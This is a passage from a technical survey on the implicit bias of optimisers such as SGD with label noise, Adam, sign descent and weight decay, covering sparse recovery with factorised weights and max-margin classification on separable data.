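SGD with label noise converges to $(2,0)$, not to the minimum-$\ell_1$ point $(0,1)$. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues treat the same case of one example and two positive features, and their condition for recovery also selects the coordinate with the smaller feature. The prediction is more sensitive to the weight on the larger feature, so that weight receives more noise.

By the Gain formula, a run from $\alpha = 1$ first fits the data near $(0.394, 0.803)$. It then passes through $(1.40, 0.30)$, $(1.87, 0.065)$ and $(1.98, 0.010)$ when $\eta^2\sigma^2k$ equals 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, it takes 30,000 steps to reach the last point. Smaller initial weights only delay this move. From $\alpha = 0.01$, the run first finds the sparse solution near $(0,1)$, then leaves it and reaches the midpoint $(1, 0.5)$ after about 50,000 steps.

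The sparse solutions $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both local minima of Adam's criterion. Between them, the criterion is highest at $(2/3, 2/3)$, the point where Adam ended in plain regression. If the $v$ weights have vanished and Adam's average of squared gradients adjusts quickly enough as the weights change, a run that fits the data moves to $(0,1)$ when $\beta_2$ is above $2/3$ and to $(2,0)$ when it is below. Adam's solution is sparse either way, but the starting point and the first phase of training determine which coefficient is nonzero.

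The stability constant can remove one of these minima. For $\varepsilon > 0$, Li, Wen and Lyu find that each $\sqrt{H_{jj}}$ in the criterion becomes

$$\sqrt{H_{jj}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{H_{jj}}}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

which is proportional to $H_{jj}$, as for SGD, when $H_{jj}$ is small. In the running example, $(0,1)$ remains a local minimum only while $\varepsilon < 4\sigma$. The default of $10^{-8}$ is far below this for any ordinary noise level.

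Rescaling the features to equal size turns the equation into $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$. All its non-negative solutions have the same $\ell_1$ norm, so SGD's criterion gives them all the same value, while Adam's criterion has two equal minima at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. So a change of units can change which solution has the lowest curvature. In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) raise this dependence on parametrisation as an objection to explaining generalisation by flatness.

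### The recovery experiment

Li, Wen and Lyu compared the methods on noiseless data with artificial label noise added, using 10,000 features and 50 non-zero coefficients. Every feature value was $1$ or $-1$, so all $h_j$ were exactly equal. They increased the number of training examples, each time training until both training and test loss had settled. They counted a test loss below 1 as recovery.

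Adam's test loss fell abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples. SGD's fell gradually, though it also became low with fewer than 1,000. Li, Wen and Lyu tried several learning rates for both methods and several values of $\rho_2$ for Adam. They also ran AdamE with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.9, and even small positive values gave the same sudden recovery as Adam.

The result for $\lambda = 0.01$ is hard to explain by the criterion. This value corresponds to the $\ell_{0.99}$ quasi-norm, which is almost the $\ell_1$ norm. The preconditioner is also almost constant, since a weight whose mean squared gradient is a million times smaller gets a step only 15% larger. The standard phase-transition formula for random features predicts that exact $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers such a target from about 350 examples, fewer than Adam needed. SGD's gradual curve above that number suggests that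 its runs had not reached the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution. They may have needed more steps, or the shrinkage and fluctuations at a finite step size may have kept them away from it. The experiment shows that Adam can recover a sparse target from less data than SGD in this setting, but not that the $\ell_{0.5}$ criterion is the reason.

### What the theory assumes

The theorem for Adam describes a run that starts close to the valley floor and continues for on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps as $\eta$ goes to zero. It also assumes that:

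- the weights that fit the data form a smooth, bounded surface on which $H$ has constant rank;
- $1-\rho_2$ shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$, so the average of squared gradients changes as slowly as the weights drift;
- $\rho_1$ stays below a fixed constant such as 0.9;
- there is no weight decay.

The constant-rank assumption fails at the sparse solution that the experiment tests. $H$ generally has rank 420 at a dense interpolator of 420 examples, but rank at most 50 at a $\beta$ with 50 non-zero coefficients and one active weight for each. The theorem can therefore describe training as it approaches a sparse solution, but not at the solution itself.

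There is also no proof that Adam reaches the global minimum of its criterion, as there is for SGD. Li, Wen and Lyu show that the gradient of $\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2})$ along the surface is zero wherever the slow movement stops, but their link to the $\ell_{0.5}$ quasi-norm applies to global minimisers. The running example has a local minimum that is not global, and with many features there can be many more.

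### Networks that mix coordinates

Label noise also shrinks weights in fully connected linear networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide network $a^\top Wx$ that starts in the kernel regime. The noise makes the second-layer weights $a$ oscillate, which steadily shrinks the first-layer weights $W$ until the network leaves that regime. The neurons then align with the true coefficient vector. On CIFAR-10, randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels during training raised the test accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 by about 1.5%. The resulting networks also kept more of their accuracy when some of their weights were removed.

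Adam did worse than SGD in deep matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices $W_L\cdots W_1$ and the target is a low-rank matrix. For SGD, *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ approximately minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the product. This holds at any depth above one when the measurements have the restricted isometry property. The nuclear norm is the matrix version of the $\ell_1$ norm, and minimising it favours low rank.

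Li, Wen and Lyu trained two-layer and five-layer networks with label noise. Adam reached a lower $\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2})$ than SGD but a higher $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, and its test error was higher at a similar training error. They used Adam's standard settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. They attribute the gap to Adam's criterion depending on individual diagonal entries of $H$, which correspond to the problem's structure only when $H$ is nearly diagonal, as it is on average in their diagonal network.

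That explanation is incomplete for two layers. Let hidden unit $k$ have incoming weights $a_k$ and outgoing weights $b_k$, so that the product is $\sum_kb_ka_k^\top$, and suppose that the product is square and the measurement matrices have independent entries of equal variance. The diagonal entries of $H$ are then roughly proportional to $\|a_k\|_2^2$ and $\|b_k\|_2^2$, and Adam's criterion is proportional to

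$$\sum_k\big(\|a_k\|_2+\|b_k\|_2\big).$$

The smallest value of this sum over all factorisations of a given matrix is twice the sum of the square roots of the matrix's singular values. This penalises rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does, so the global minimum of Adam's criterion should favour low rank. The failure is more likely because Adam stops at a local minimum where the solution is spread across many hidden units, or because it had not finished its slow movement.

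## Sign descent and weight decay on factorised weights

Neural networks multiply weights together, and Adam rescales the step on each weight, so both kinds of coordinate scaling often act at once. Without noise, they partly cancel. Gradient flow on a product of two weights speeds up large coefficients and leads to sparse solutions, but sign descent weakens this effect by moving every weight at the same speed. Under label noise, however, Li and colleagues expected Adam to recover sparse targets more efficiently than SGD.

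### From gradient flow to sign descent

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, study a family of flows that connects the two methods. Every weight $w$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_wL)\,|\nabla_wL|^{q-1}, \qquad 1\le q\le 2.$$

For $q=2$ the flow is gradient flow, and for $q=1$ it is sign descent with vanishing steps. Up to its overall speed, the flow is steepest descent for the $\ell_p$ norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

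Let one coefficient be the product $\beta = mw$, and let $g$ be its gradient. The gradients of the two weights are then $wg$ and $mg$, so

$$\frac{d|m|^q}{dt} = q\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\,|m|^{q-1}\,\frac{dm}{dt} = -q\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta g)\,|\beta g|^{q-1}.$$

The right-hand side depends on $m$ and $w$ only through their product. Hence $|w|^q$ changes at the same rate, and the difference

$$|m|^q - |w|^q = \lambda$$

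stays constant. For $q=2$ this is the familiar balance $m^2-w^2$. For $q=1$ it is $|m|-|w|$, because sign descent changes both magnitudes by the same amount.

The balance determines the preconditioner. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\big(|m|^q+|w|^q\big)\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|g|^{q-1}.$$

Since $(|m|^q+|w|^q)^2 = (|m|^q-|w|^q)^2 + 4|mw|^q$, the factor in front is

$$\sqrt{4|\beta|^q+\lambda^2}.$$

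### ℓ1 for gradient flow, ℓ1.5 for sign descent

The potential $R$ has the inverse of this factor as its second derivative. Integrating once from zero gives, for positive $\beta$,

$$R'(\beta) = \tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta}{\lambda}\ \ (q=2), \qquad R'(\beta) = \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{4\beta+\lambda^2}-\lambda\Big)\ \ (q=1).$$

Up to a constant factor, the $q=2$ expression is the derivative of the hyperbolic entropy, which becomes $\ell_1$-like as $\lambda\to0$. The $q=1$ expression instead tends to $\sqrt\beta$. This limit is ten times as large at $\beta=1$ as at $\beta=0.01$, whereas the $\ell_1$ norm has the same derivative at both points. Integrating $\sqrt\beta$ gives $\tfrac23|\beta|^{3/2}$, so sign descent has an $\ell_{1.5}$-like geometry however small the initial weights are.

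With $L$ factors and $\lambda=0$, every factor has magnitude $|\beta|^{1/L}$ and the preconditioner is $L|\beta|^{q(L-1)/L}$. The potential is then proportional to

$$|\beta|^{\,2-q(L-1)/L},$$

provided that $q(L-1)/L$, which Jacobs and colleagues call the metric exponent, is below 1. For sign descent the power is $1+1/L$: 1.5 with two layers, 1.33 with three and 1.1 with ten. It reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite depth.

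When the metric exponent is 1, the potential is the entropy that leads to $\ell_1$ for small weights. When the exponent is above 1, as it is for gradient flow with three or more layers, small weights still lead to $\ell_1$, but a constant gradient would drive the weights to infinity in finite time. The convergence theorem of Jacobs and colleagues therefore covers sign descent at every depth, but covers gradient flow only with two layers.

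### Why the potential does not select the end point

The Bregman characterisation of gradient flow depends on the total change in $\nabla R$ lying in the row space of $X$. For smaller $q$ this change is

$$\nabla R(\beta_\infty)-\nabla R(\beta_0) = -\int_0^\infty \mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{q-1}\,dt.$$

Raising each entry of $g$ to a power generally moves the vector out of the row space, so the proof fails.

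In the running example, $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$, the change in $\nabla R$ is a multiple of $(1, 2^{q-1})$ instead of $(1,2)$. For a two-layer product starting at $\beta=0$ with very small $\lambda$, this gives the following endpoints.

| $q$ | Power in the potential | End point | Minimiser of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | $(0.667, 0.667)$ | $(0.222, 0.889)$ |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | $(0.222, 0.889)$ | $(0.061, 0.970)$ |
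| 1.8 | 1.1 | $(0.004, 0.998)$ | $(0.001, 1.000)$ |
| 2 | 1 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

Sign descent on factorised weights ends at the same point as sign descent on plain coefficients. Both gradient entries have the same sign, so weights that start equal in the two coordinates stay equal. This holds at every depth and initial scale, and for the standard network $u\odot u - v\odot v$. The $\ell_{1.5}$ geometry describes how fast the coefficients move, but they do not end at the $\ell_{1.5}$ solution.

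No other smooth, strictly convex potential can describe sign descent either. Starting from equal weights, sign descent reaches $(1,1)$ on both $\beta_1+2\beta_2=3$ and $2\beta_1+\beta_2=3$. For a potential to have its minimum on both lines at $(1,1)$, its gradient there would have to be a multiple of both $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and therefore zero. By the same argument, the gradient would also have to be zero at $(2,2)$ and every other point with equal coordinates, but the gradient of a strictly convex function can be zero at only one point.

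For $q$ strictly between 1 and 2, the evidence is less complete. Jacobs and colleagues claim, citing Gunasekar and colleagues, that no such characterisation is possible unless $q=2$. But Gunasekar and colleagues reported only that they could not find a useful one for general norms, and their $\ell_{4/3}$ counterexample corresponds to $q=4$, which is outside this range.

### Leaving the saddle

A product of weights has a saddle point wherever two factors of the same coefficient are zero and the other factors and the gradient $g$ are nonzero. Small initial weights are close to such a point. If one factor starts at zero and the others at $s$, the preconditioner starts at its minimum, $s^{q(L-1)}$. For $s = 0.1$ and three layers, this minimum is 0.0001 for gradient flow and 0.01 for sign descent.

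We can compute the delay exactly if we hold the gradient at size 1. The table shows how long a coefficient takes to grow from zero to 1 when $s = 0.1$.

| Layers | Gradient flow | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 46 million | 0.91 |

Under gradient flow, each weight grows slowly until the product of the others has grown, and this delay increases rapidly with depth. Each weight instead grows at speed 1 under sign descent, however small its gradient is.

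Jacobs and colleagues compared sign descent with gradient descent by training a three-layer diagonal linear network on a regression problem with 300 Gaussian examples and 100 features. Five true coefficients were 1 and the rest were zero. One factor started at zero and the other two at 0.1, and both methods used a step size of 0.0001. There is only one minimum because there are more examples than features, so the experiment compares speed and not implicit bias. Gradient descent took much longer to leave the saddle and reach the minimum, and the gap grew with depth.

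The difference depends partly on using equal step sizes. According to the table, a step size about 16 times larger would remove most of the difference at three layers, if training remained stable. No practical step size would do so at ten layers. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that slow escape at small step sizes is one reason Adam often beats SGD in fine-tuning.

Faster escape from zero has a drawback, because slow movement near zero also keeps irrelevant coefficients small. Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* for networks with pointwise products of weights, where the geometry that promotes sparsity also slows movement near zero and makes it harder for parameters to change sign.

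Sign descent also changes the order of learning. Under gradient flow with very small weights, large coefficients appear first. If the features do not interfere with each other, sign descent grows all coefficients of a two-layer product at the same rate, and one of size $b$ reaches its final value after a time of about $\sqrt b$, so the smallest coefficients converge first. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same order for matrices trained with Muon, an optimiser that gives every singular direction of an update equal size. Muon learns all the leading singular vectors at the same rate, and the smallest singular values converge first. Once the factors $P$ and $Q$ have aligned with each other and the target, Muon conserves $\sqrt{P^\top P}-\sqrt{Q^\top Q}$, the matrix version of $|m|-|w|$.

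### Sparse recovery with ten layers

In a second experiment, Jacobs and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80, fewer than the number of features. Without weight decay, sign descent ended at a distance of 7.1 from the true coefficients with one layer, 0.48 with two and 0.0002 with ten. Gradient descent came close to the true coefficients with two layers. With ten, it did not leave the saddle, because its million steps covered only 100 units of time, far short of the millions in the table.

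The recovery at ten layers is consistent with the power of 1.1 in the potential, but the running example ends at $(2/3,2/3)$ at any depth, probably because its gradient signs never change. With 80 equations, the gradient of an irrelevant coefficient can change sign as soon as the coefficient becomes noticeable, and sign descent then pushes the coefficient back towards zero. In a ten-layer product, the coefficient is tiny over a wide range of weights, so the weights can move back and forth in that range without affecting the predictions.

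Depth does not guarantee recovery of the sparse target. With 40 examples, the networks did not find it under full-batch training, although batches of 5 helped. Jacobs and colleagues explain the benefit of noise with a gradient that is $-0.01$ or $0.03$ with equal probability. Full-batch sign descent would follow its positive mean at full speed, but mini-batch steps cancel on average because the mean of the sign is zero. Mini-batches therefore reduce the effect of weak gradients whose sign varies between batches.

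### What the stability constant changes

Wang and Klabjan (2024), in *A Mirror Descent Perspective of Smoothed Sign Descent*, study the simplified Adam rule with stability constant $\varepsilon$ on the standard two-layer network. With vanishing steps, each weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\nabla_wL}{|\nabla_wL|+\varepsilon}.$$

When a coefficient grows in the positive direction and $\varepsilon=0$, $u$ rises and $v$ falls at speed 1, so $v$ reaches zero at time $\alpha$. For small $\varepsilon$, Wang and Klabjan prove that $v$ falls to order $\varepsilon$ by time $2\alpha$. So the product $uv$ shrinks, whereas gradient flow keeps it at $\alpha^2$.

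To describe the rest of the run they use the potential

$$\Phi_t(\beta) = \frac23\sum_i\big(|\beta_i|+v_i(t)^2\big)^{3/2}.$$

Its derivative is $\sqrt{|\beta_i|+v_i^2}$ times the sign of $\beta_i$, and this square root is the larger of the two weights. That weight moves at nearly constant speed while its gradient is well above $\varepsilon$. Once the gradient falls below $\varepsilon$, the speed becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, so coordinates with larger gradients move further in the final stage.

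If the total change in the larger weights lay in the row space, the end point would minimise a variant of the Bregman divergence that accounts for the changing potential. Wang and Klabjan bound the length of the part of the change outside the row space. Solving the equations for the running example with $\alpha=0.1$ gives these values.

| | $\beta$ | Length outside the row space |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, $\varepsilon=0$ | $(0.67, 0.67)$ | 0.32 |
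| Smoothed sign descent, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $(0.61, 0.69)$ | 0.28 |
| Minimiser of the divergence | $(0.27, 0.87)$ | 0 |

The departure is large, and a moderate $\varepsilon$ removes only a small part of it. The theorem's bound is 0.423 for very small $\varepsilon$. Wang and Klabjan prove that the bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows within a certain interval, but here it falls by less than half a per cent. Their simulations support the direction of the effect more strongly than the bound does, since larger $\varepsilon$ brought the solutions closer to the minimiser.

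When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, a case their theory does not cover, the method becomes slow gradient flow and ends at $(0.097, 0.952)$ for this $\alpha$. On plain coefficients, the same change leads only to $(0.4, 0.8)$. Tuning $\varepsilon$ in a product of weights can therefore move the solution from dense to nearly sparse.

These results assume that no feature is non-zero in more than one example, which splits the problem into separate equations. The bound also requires exactly two features per example. Real data violate both assumptions. When examples share features, their overlapping equations can cause gradient signs to change, an effect that does not occur in this model.

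Wang and Klabjan also extend the potential to depth $L$ with power $2-1/L$, so it approaches the squared $\ell_2$ norm as depth grows. Their result agrees with that of Jacobs and colleagues only at $L=2$. Sign descent moves the weight $|\beta|^{1/L}$ at constant speed, so the potential's derivative should be proportional to $|\beta|^{1/L}$ and its power should be $1+1/L$. More depth then brings the geometry closer to $\ell_1$, as the ten-layer experiment also suggests.

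### ℓ2 decay on two factors is an ℓ1 penalty

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. In gradient descent it is equivalent to an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights. On a product of two factors, this becomes an $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients:

$$\min_{m,w}\ L(m\odot w)+\frac\gamma2\big(\|m\|_2^2+\|w\|_2^2\big) \;=\; \min_\beta\ L(\beta)+\gamma\|\beta\|_1.$$

To prove it, fix $\beta$ and choose the cheapest factors. In each coordinate,

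$$\tfrac12(m^2+w^2) = |mw| + \tfrac12\big(|m|-|w|\big)^2 \ge |\beta|,$$

with equality when $|m|=|w|=\sqrt{|\beta|}$. Jacobs and colleagues, who credit the result to Ziyin and Wang (2022), note that the local minima correspond as well. If $|m|\ne|w|$, making the factors slightly more equal while preserving their product lowers the penalty, so unbalanced weights cannot be a local minimum.

With $L$ factors, the penalty becomes $\tfrac{\gamma L}{2}\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}$. For non-zero $\beta$, $\tfrac L2|\beta|^{2/L}$ approaches $\log|\beta|$ plus a constant as $L$ grows. The logarithm favours zeros much more strongly than $\ell_1$ but is not convex.

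Under gradient flow, weight decay also shrinks the balance $m^2-w^2$ by a factor $e^{-2\gamma t}$, so the hyperbolic entropy changes as if training had started from smaller weights. Once the balance has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the effective $\alpha$ is a hundred times smaller, and switching off the decay does not restore it. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) analyses such lasting changes for general penalties, including changes in the type of bias.

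### Coupled and decoupled decay

Adaptive methods can apply weight decay in two ways. Coupled decay adds $\gamma w$ to the gradient before the adaptive scaling. Decoupled decay, used in AdamW, scales only the loss gradient and subtracts a multiple of $w$ separately. The two are identical for gradient descent.

Coupled decay applies the optimiser to the penalised loss. The optimiser affects the path, but a run can settle only at stationary points of that loss. In the two-layer running example, the minimum is $(0,\,1-\gamma/4)$, so a small coupled decay makes the sparse solution the target even for sign descent.

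Decoupled decay depends on the geometry. With balanced factors it adds $-\gamma L\beta$ to the movement of $\beta$. Dividing by the preconditioner $L|\beta|^{q(L-1)/L}$ gives an extra term $\gamma\beta\,|\beta|^{-q(L-1)/L}$ in the mirror flow, which is the derivative of

$$\frac{\gamma}{2-q(L-1)/L}\;|\beta|^{\,2-q(L-1)/L}.$$

If the power is zero, a logarithm replaces it. Jacobs and colleagues compare the resulting regularisers for two layers and in the limit of infinite depth.

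| | Coupled, $L=2$ | Coupled, $L\to\infty$ | Decoupled, $L=2$ | Decoupled, $L\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $\ell_1$ | log | $\ell_1$ | log |
| Sign descent | $\ell_1$ | log | $\ell_{1.5}$ | $\ell_1$ |

Sign descent with decoupled decay thus needs infinite depth to match the regulariser that coupled decay provides with two layers. Even this comparison makes decoupled decay look better than it is if the last two columns are read as objectives that training minimises. In the running example, sign descent and decoupled decay both change equal weights by equal amounts, so the two coefficients stay equal. For small $\gamma$, the run ends near $(2/3,2/3)$ at every depth, not at the $\ell_{1.5}$ or $\ell_1$ solution.

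Under decoupled decay, the difference $|m|^q-|w|^q$ shrinks by a factor $e^{-q\gamma t}$, so the factors become balanced for every $q$. Under coupled decay, the difference follows this law only for $q=2$. Jacobs and colleagues tested both kinds of decay in the 80-example regression, using sign descent with ten layers.

| Decay | Distance from predicted balance | Distance from true coefficients |
|---|---|---|
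| None | 0.00015 | 0.00021 |
| Coupled, 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.0030 |
| Decoupled, 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0000079 |

Decoupled decay improved recovery here, while coupled decay made it worse. Shrinkage may account for part of the error with coupled decay, because an explicit penalty moves the minimum away from an exact fit. Sign descent with small decoupled decay can still fit the data exactly, because the loss gradient moves each weight at full speed however small the gradient becomes.

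With two layers, neither coupled nor decoupled decay helped much. The distance was 0.48 without decay, and across three decay strengths it was 0.47 to 0.48 with coupled decay and 0.41 to 0.48 with decoupled decay. The coupled result is surprising, because 80 Gaussian examples are easily enough for $\ell_1$ minimisation to recover five non-zero coefficients out of 100. The runs had probably not reached the minimum of the penalised loss, so the equivalence with an $\ell_1$ penalty does not guarantee that sign descent finds the sparse solution within a given number of steps.

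## Classifying separable data with adaptive methods

In regression, training can stop once the coefficients fit the data. With logistic loss, if some $\beta$ classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so the coefficients grow without bound. The predicted class then depends only on their direction, which depends on how the method scales coordinates. For Adam, the direction also depends on the batch size, the stability constant and the learning-rate schedule.

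### Margins and the point (1, 2)

Let each label $y_i$ be $1$ or $-1$. The margin of example $i$ is $m_i = y_i\langle x_i,\beta\rangle$, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Data are separable if some $\beta$ makes every margin positive. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$ is close to the exponential loss $e^{-m_i}$ when the margin is large.

For a given norm, the max-margin direction is the direction of the unit-norm vector whose smallest margin is largest. It is also the direction of the solution to

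$$\min_\beta \|\beta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

which is minimum-norm interpolation with inequalities in place of equations.

Suppose the only data point is $x = (1,2)$ with label $1$. Up to scale, the problem is then the running example $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$. The max-margin direction is $(1,2)$ for the $\ell_2$ norm, $(1,1)$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $(0,1)$ for $\ell_1$.

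*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2018) proved that gradient descent on plain coefficients converges in direction to the $\ell_2$ max-margin solution. The gradient weights each example by about $e^{-m_i}$, where $m_i$ is its margin. As the coefficients grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the support vectors, the examples with the smallest margins. In the limit, the direction of $\beta$ is a positive combination of support vectors, each multiplied by its label, which is the optimality condition for the $\ell_2$ problem.

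Sign descent favours the $\ell_\infty$ direction, and a short calculation shows why. Let the loss be $L = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$, let every coefficient move at speed 1, and let $\gamma_\infty$ be the largest possible smallest margin among vectors with $\|\beta\|_\infty\le1$. If $b$ is a vector that attains it, then

$$\|g\|_1 \ \ge\ -\langle g, b\rangle = \sum_i e^{-m_i}\,y_i\langle x_i, b\rangle \ \ge\ \gamma_\infty L.$$

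Sign descent lowers $L$ at the rate $\|g\|_1$, so $L(t) \le L(0)\,e^{-\gamma_\infty t}$ and the smallest margin is at least $\gamma_\infty t - \log L(0)$. By time $t$, no coefficient has moved by more than $t$, so the ratio of the smallest margin to $\|\beta\|_\infty$ tends to $\gamma_\infty$, its largest possible value.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for steepest descent in any norm. In regression, the same methods can fail to reach the minimum-norm solution, because the iterates travel only a finite distance and the early part of their path affects where they end up. On separable data, the iterates grow without bound, so the constant $\log L(0)$ becomes negligible.

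Gradient descent on a diagonal network favours a large margin relative to the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) that this preference, like an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, favours a small $\ell_1$ norm of $\beta$ with two layers and a small $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm with $L\ge3$ layers. The quasi-norm is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which satisfies the first-order optimality conditions but may not be the best solution.

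| Method | Favoured margin | Direction for $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, plain coefficients | $\ell_2$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Sign descent, plain coefficients | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1,1)$ |
| Gradient descent, two-layer diagonal network | $\ell_1$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Gradient descent, $L\ge3$ layers | $\ell_{2/L}$, stationary point | $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ |

With three layers, gradient flow from equal weights converges in direction to $(0,1)$, but it converges in direction to $(1,0)$ if the first coordinate's weights start more than twice as large as the second's. With two layers, it converges in direction to $(0,1)$ from any positive starting weights.

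### How small the loss has to be

In regression, a two-layer network needs a small $\alpha$ to reach the $\ell_1$ solution. In classification it reaches the $\ell_1$ direction from any $\alpha$, but it may take impossibly long. For the point $(1,2)$, gradient flow follows the same curve as in the regression example,

$$\beta = 2\alpha^2(\sinh a,\ \sinh 2a), \qquad \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} = \frac{1}{2\cosh a},$$

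with $a$ growing from zero. The ratio starts at $1/2$, the $\ell_2$ direction, and falls to zero, the $\ell_1$ direction.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta_1/\beta_2$ at a loss of $10^{-10}$ | Loss at which $\beta_1/\beta_2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | about $10^{-870{,}000}$ |
| 1 | 0.285 | about $10^{-8{,}700}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | about $10^{-87}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, derived the general relation for large $\alpha$. They assume that the support vectors stay the same late in training. The direction of $\beta$ is then the max-margin direction for the hyperbolic entropy with $\alpha^2$ replaced by

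$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\log(1/\text{loss})}.$$

Training for longer therefore acts like starting from smaller weights, but making the effective $\alpha$ ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many digits of accuracy in the loss.

On a data set with three examples and three features, Moroshko and colleagues found that a network with $\alpha = 1$ had to reach a loss of about $10^{-434}$ to get close to the $\ell_1$ direction. With $\alpha = 100$, the loss had to fall to about $10^{-8700}$ before the network even left the neighbourhood of the $\ell_2$ direction. At losses that ordinary training reaches, a network therefore shows the sparse bias only if its initial weights are small, much as in regression.

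Coming within a relative error $\delta$ of the $\ell_1$ limit requires $\log(1/\text{loss})$ to be exponential in $1/\delta$ with two layers, but only polynomial with $L\ge3$. For these deeper networks, the $\ell_1$ direction may be temporary, since the final limit is a stationary point of the $\ell_{2/L}$ problem. In simulations with three layers and large $\alpha$, the classifier's direction first approached the $\ell_2$ solution, then moved towards the $\ell_1$ solution, and finally towards the $\ell_{2/3}$ solution.

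### AdaGrad, and Adam with and without ε

The first result on adaptive methods concerned AdaGrad. As Gronich and Vardi recount in *Watch Your Step* (2026), Qian and Qian (2019) observed that on separable data AdaGrad's preconditioner converges to a limit that depends on the optimisation path. The gradients vanish as the loss does, so the sum of squared gradients in coordinate $i$ approaches a finite value $A_i$. AdaGrad therefore approaches gradient descent with the constant factors $1/\sqrt{A_i}$, and it maximises the margin for the weighted norm whose square is $\sum_i\sqrt{A_i}\,\beta_i^2$.

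The weights $\sqrt{A_i}$ depend on where training starts, because the largest gradients usually come early. With the single example $(1,2)$, the weights are proportional to $(1,2)$, and dividing the gradient by them gives the direction $(1,1)$. If we add the example $(10,0)$ with label $1$ and start with a negative $\beta_1$, the model initially misclassifies the new example, whose gradients increase only $A_1$. If they double $\sqrt{A_1}$ relative to $\sqrt{A_2}$, the final direction is $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The added example permanently changes the classifier, even though it ends up with twice the margin of the other example and no longer affects the gradient.

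Adam at first seemed to maximize the $\ell_2$ margin. In *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) kept the stability constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator of Adam's update. As in regression, Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum once the gradients are much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

Training also gets close to this limit only at extremely small losses. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and the example $(1,2)$, a run from zero moves along $(1,1)$ until the loss is about $10^{-8}$ and both coefficients are about 6.1. If it then switches abruptly to gradient descent, $\beta_1/\beta_2$ starts to fall from 1 towards 0.5, but it reaches 0.6 only when the loss is about $10^{-35}$.

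Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) therefore set $\varepsilon = 0$ in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, and proved that full-batch Adam with a decaying learning rate converges to the $\ell_\infty$ max-margin direction on linear models. As the learning rate shrinks, the gradient changes by a smaller fraction over the steps that dominate Adam's moving averages. The two averages then approximate the current gradient and its square, so Adam's update is close to the sign of the gradient. The result suggested that sign descent is a good model of Adam in classification, but it doesn't cover mini-batches, constant learning rates or networks.

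### Batch size one

Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that the $\ell_\infty$ bias can disappear when Adam uses one example per step. They set $\varepsilon=0$ and go through the $n$ examples in a fixed order. Write $g^{(i)}$ for the gradient on example $i$. When $\rho_2$ is close to 1, the change in $\beta$ over one pass is approximately proportional to

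$$-\frac{\sum_i g^{(i)}}{\sqrt{\sum_i g^{(i)}\odot g^{(i)}}}.$$

Full-batch Adam divides the summed gradient by the square root of its square, which leaves only the sign of each coordinate. Per-example Adam squares each example's gradient before summing. If the gradients from different examples have opposite signs in a coordinate, they cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so that coordinate moves slowly.

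Their clearest case has four examples, all with label 1:

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4).$$

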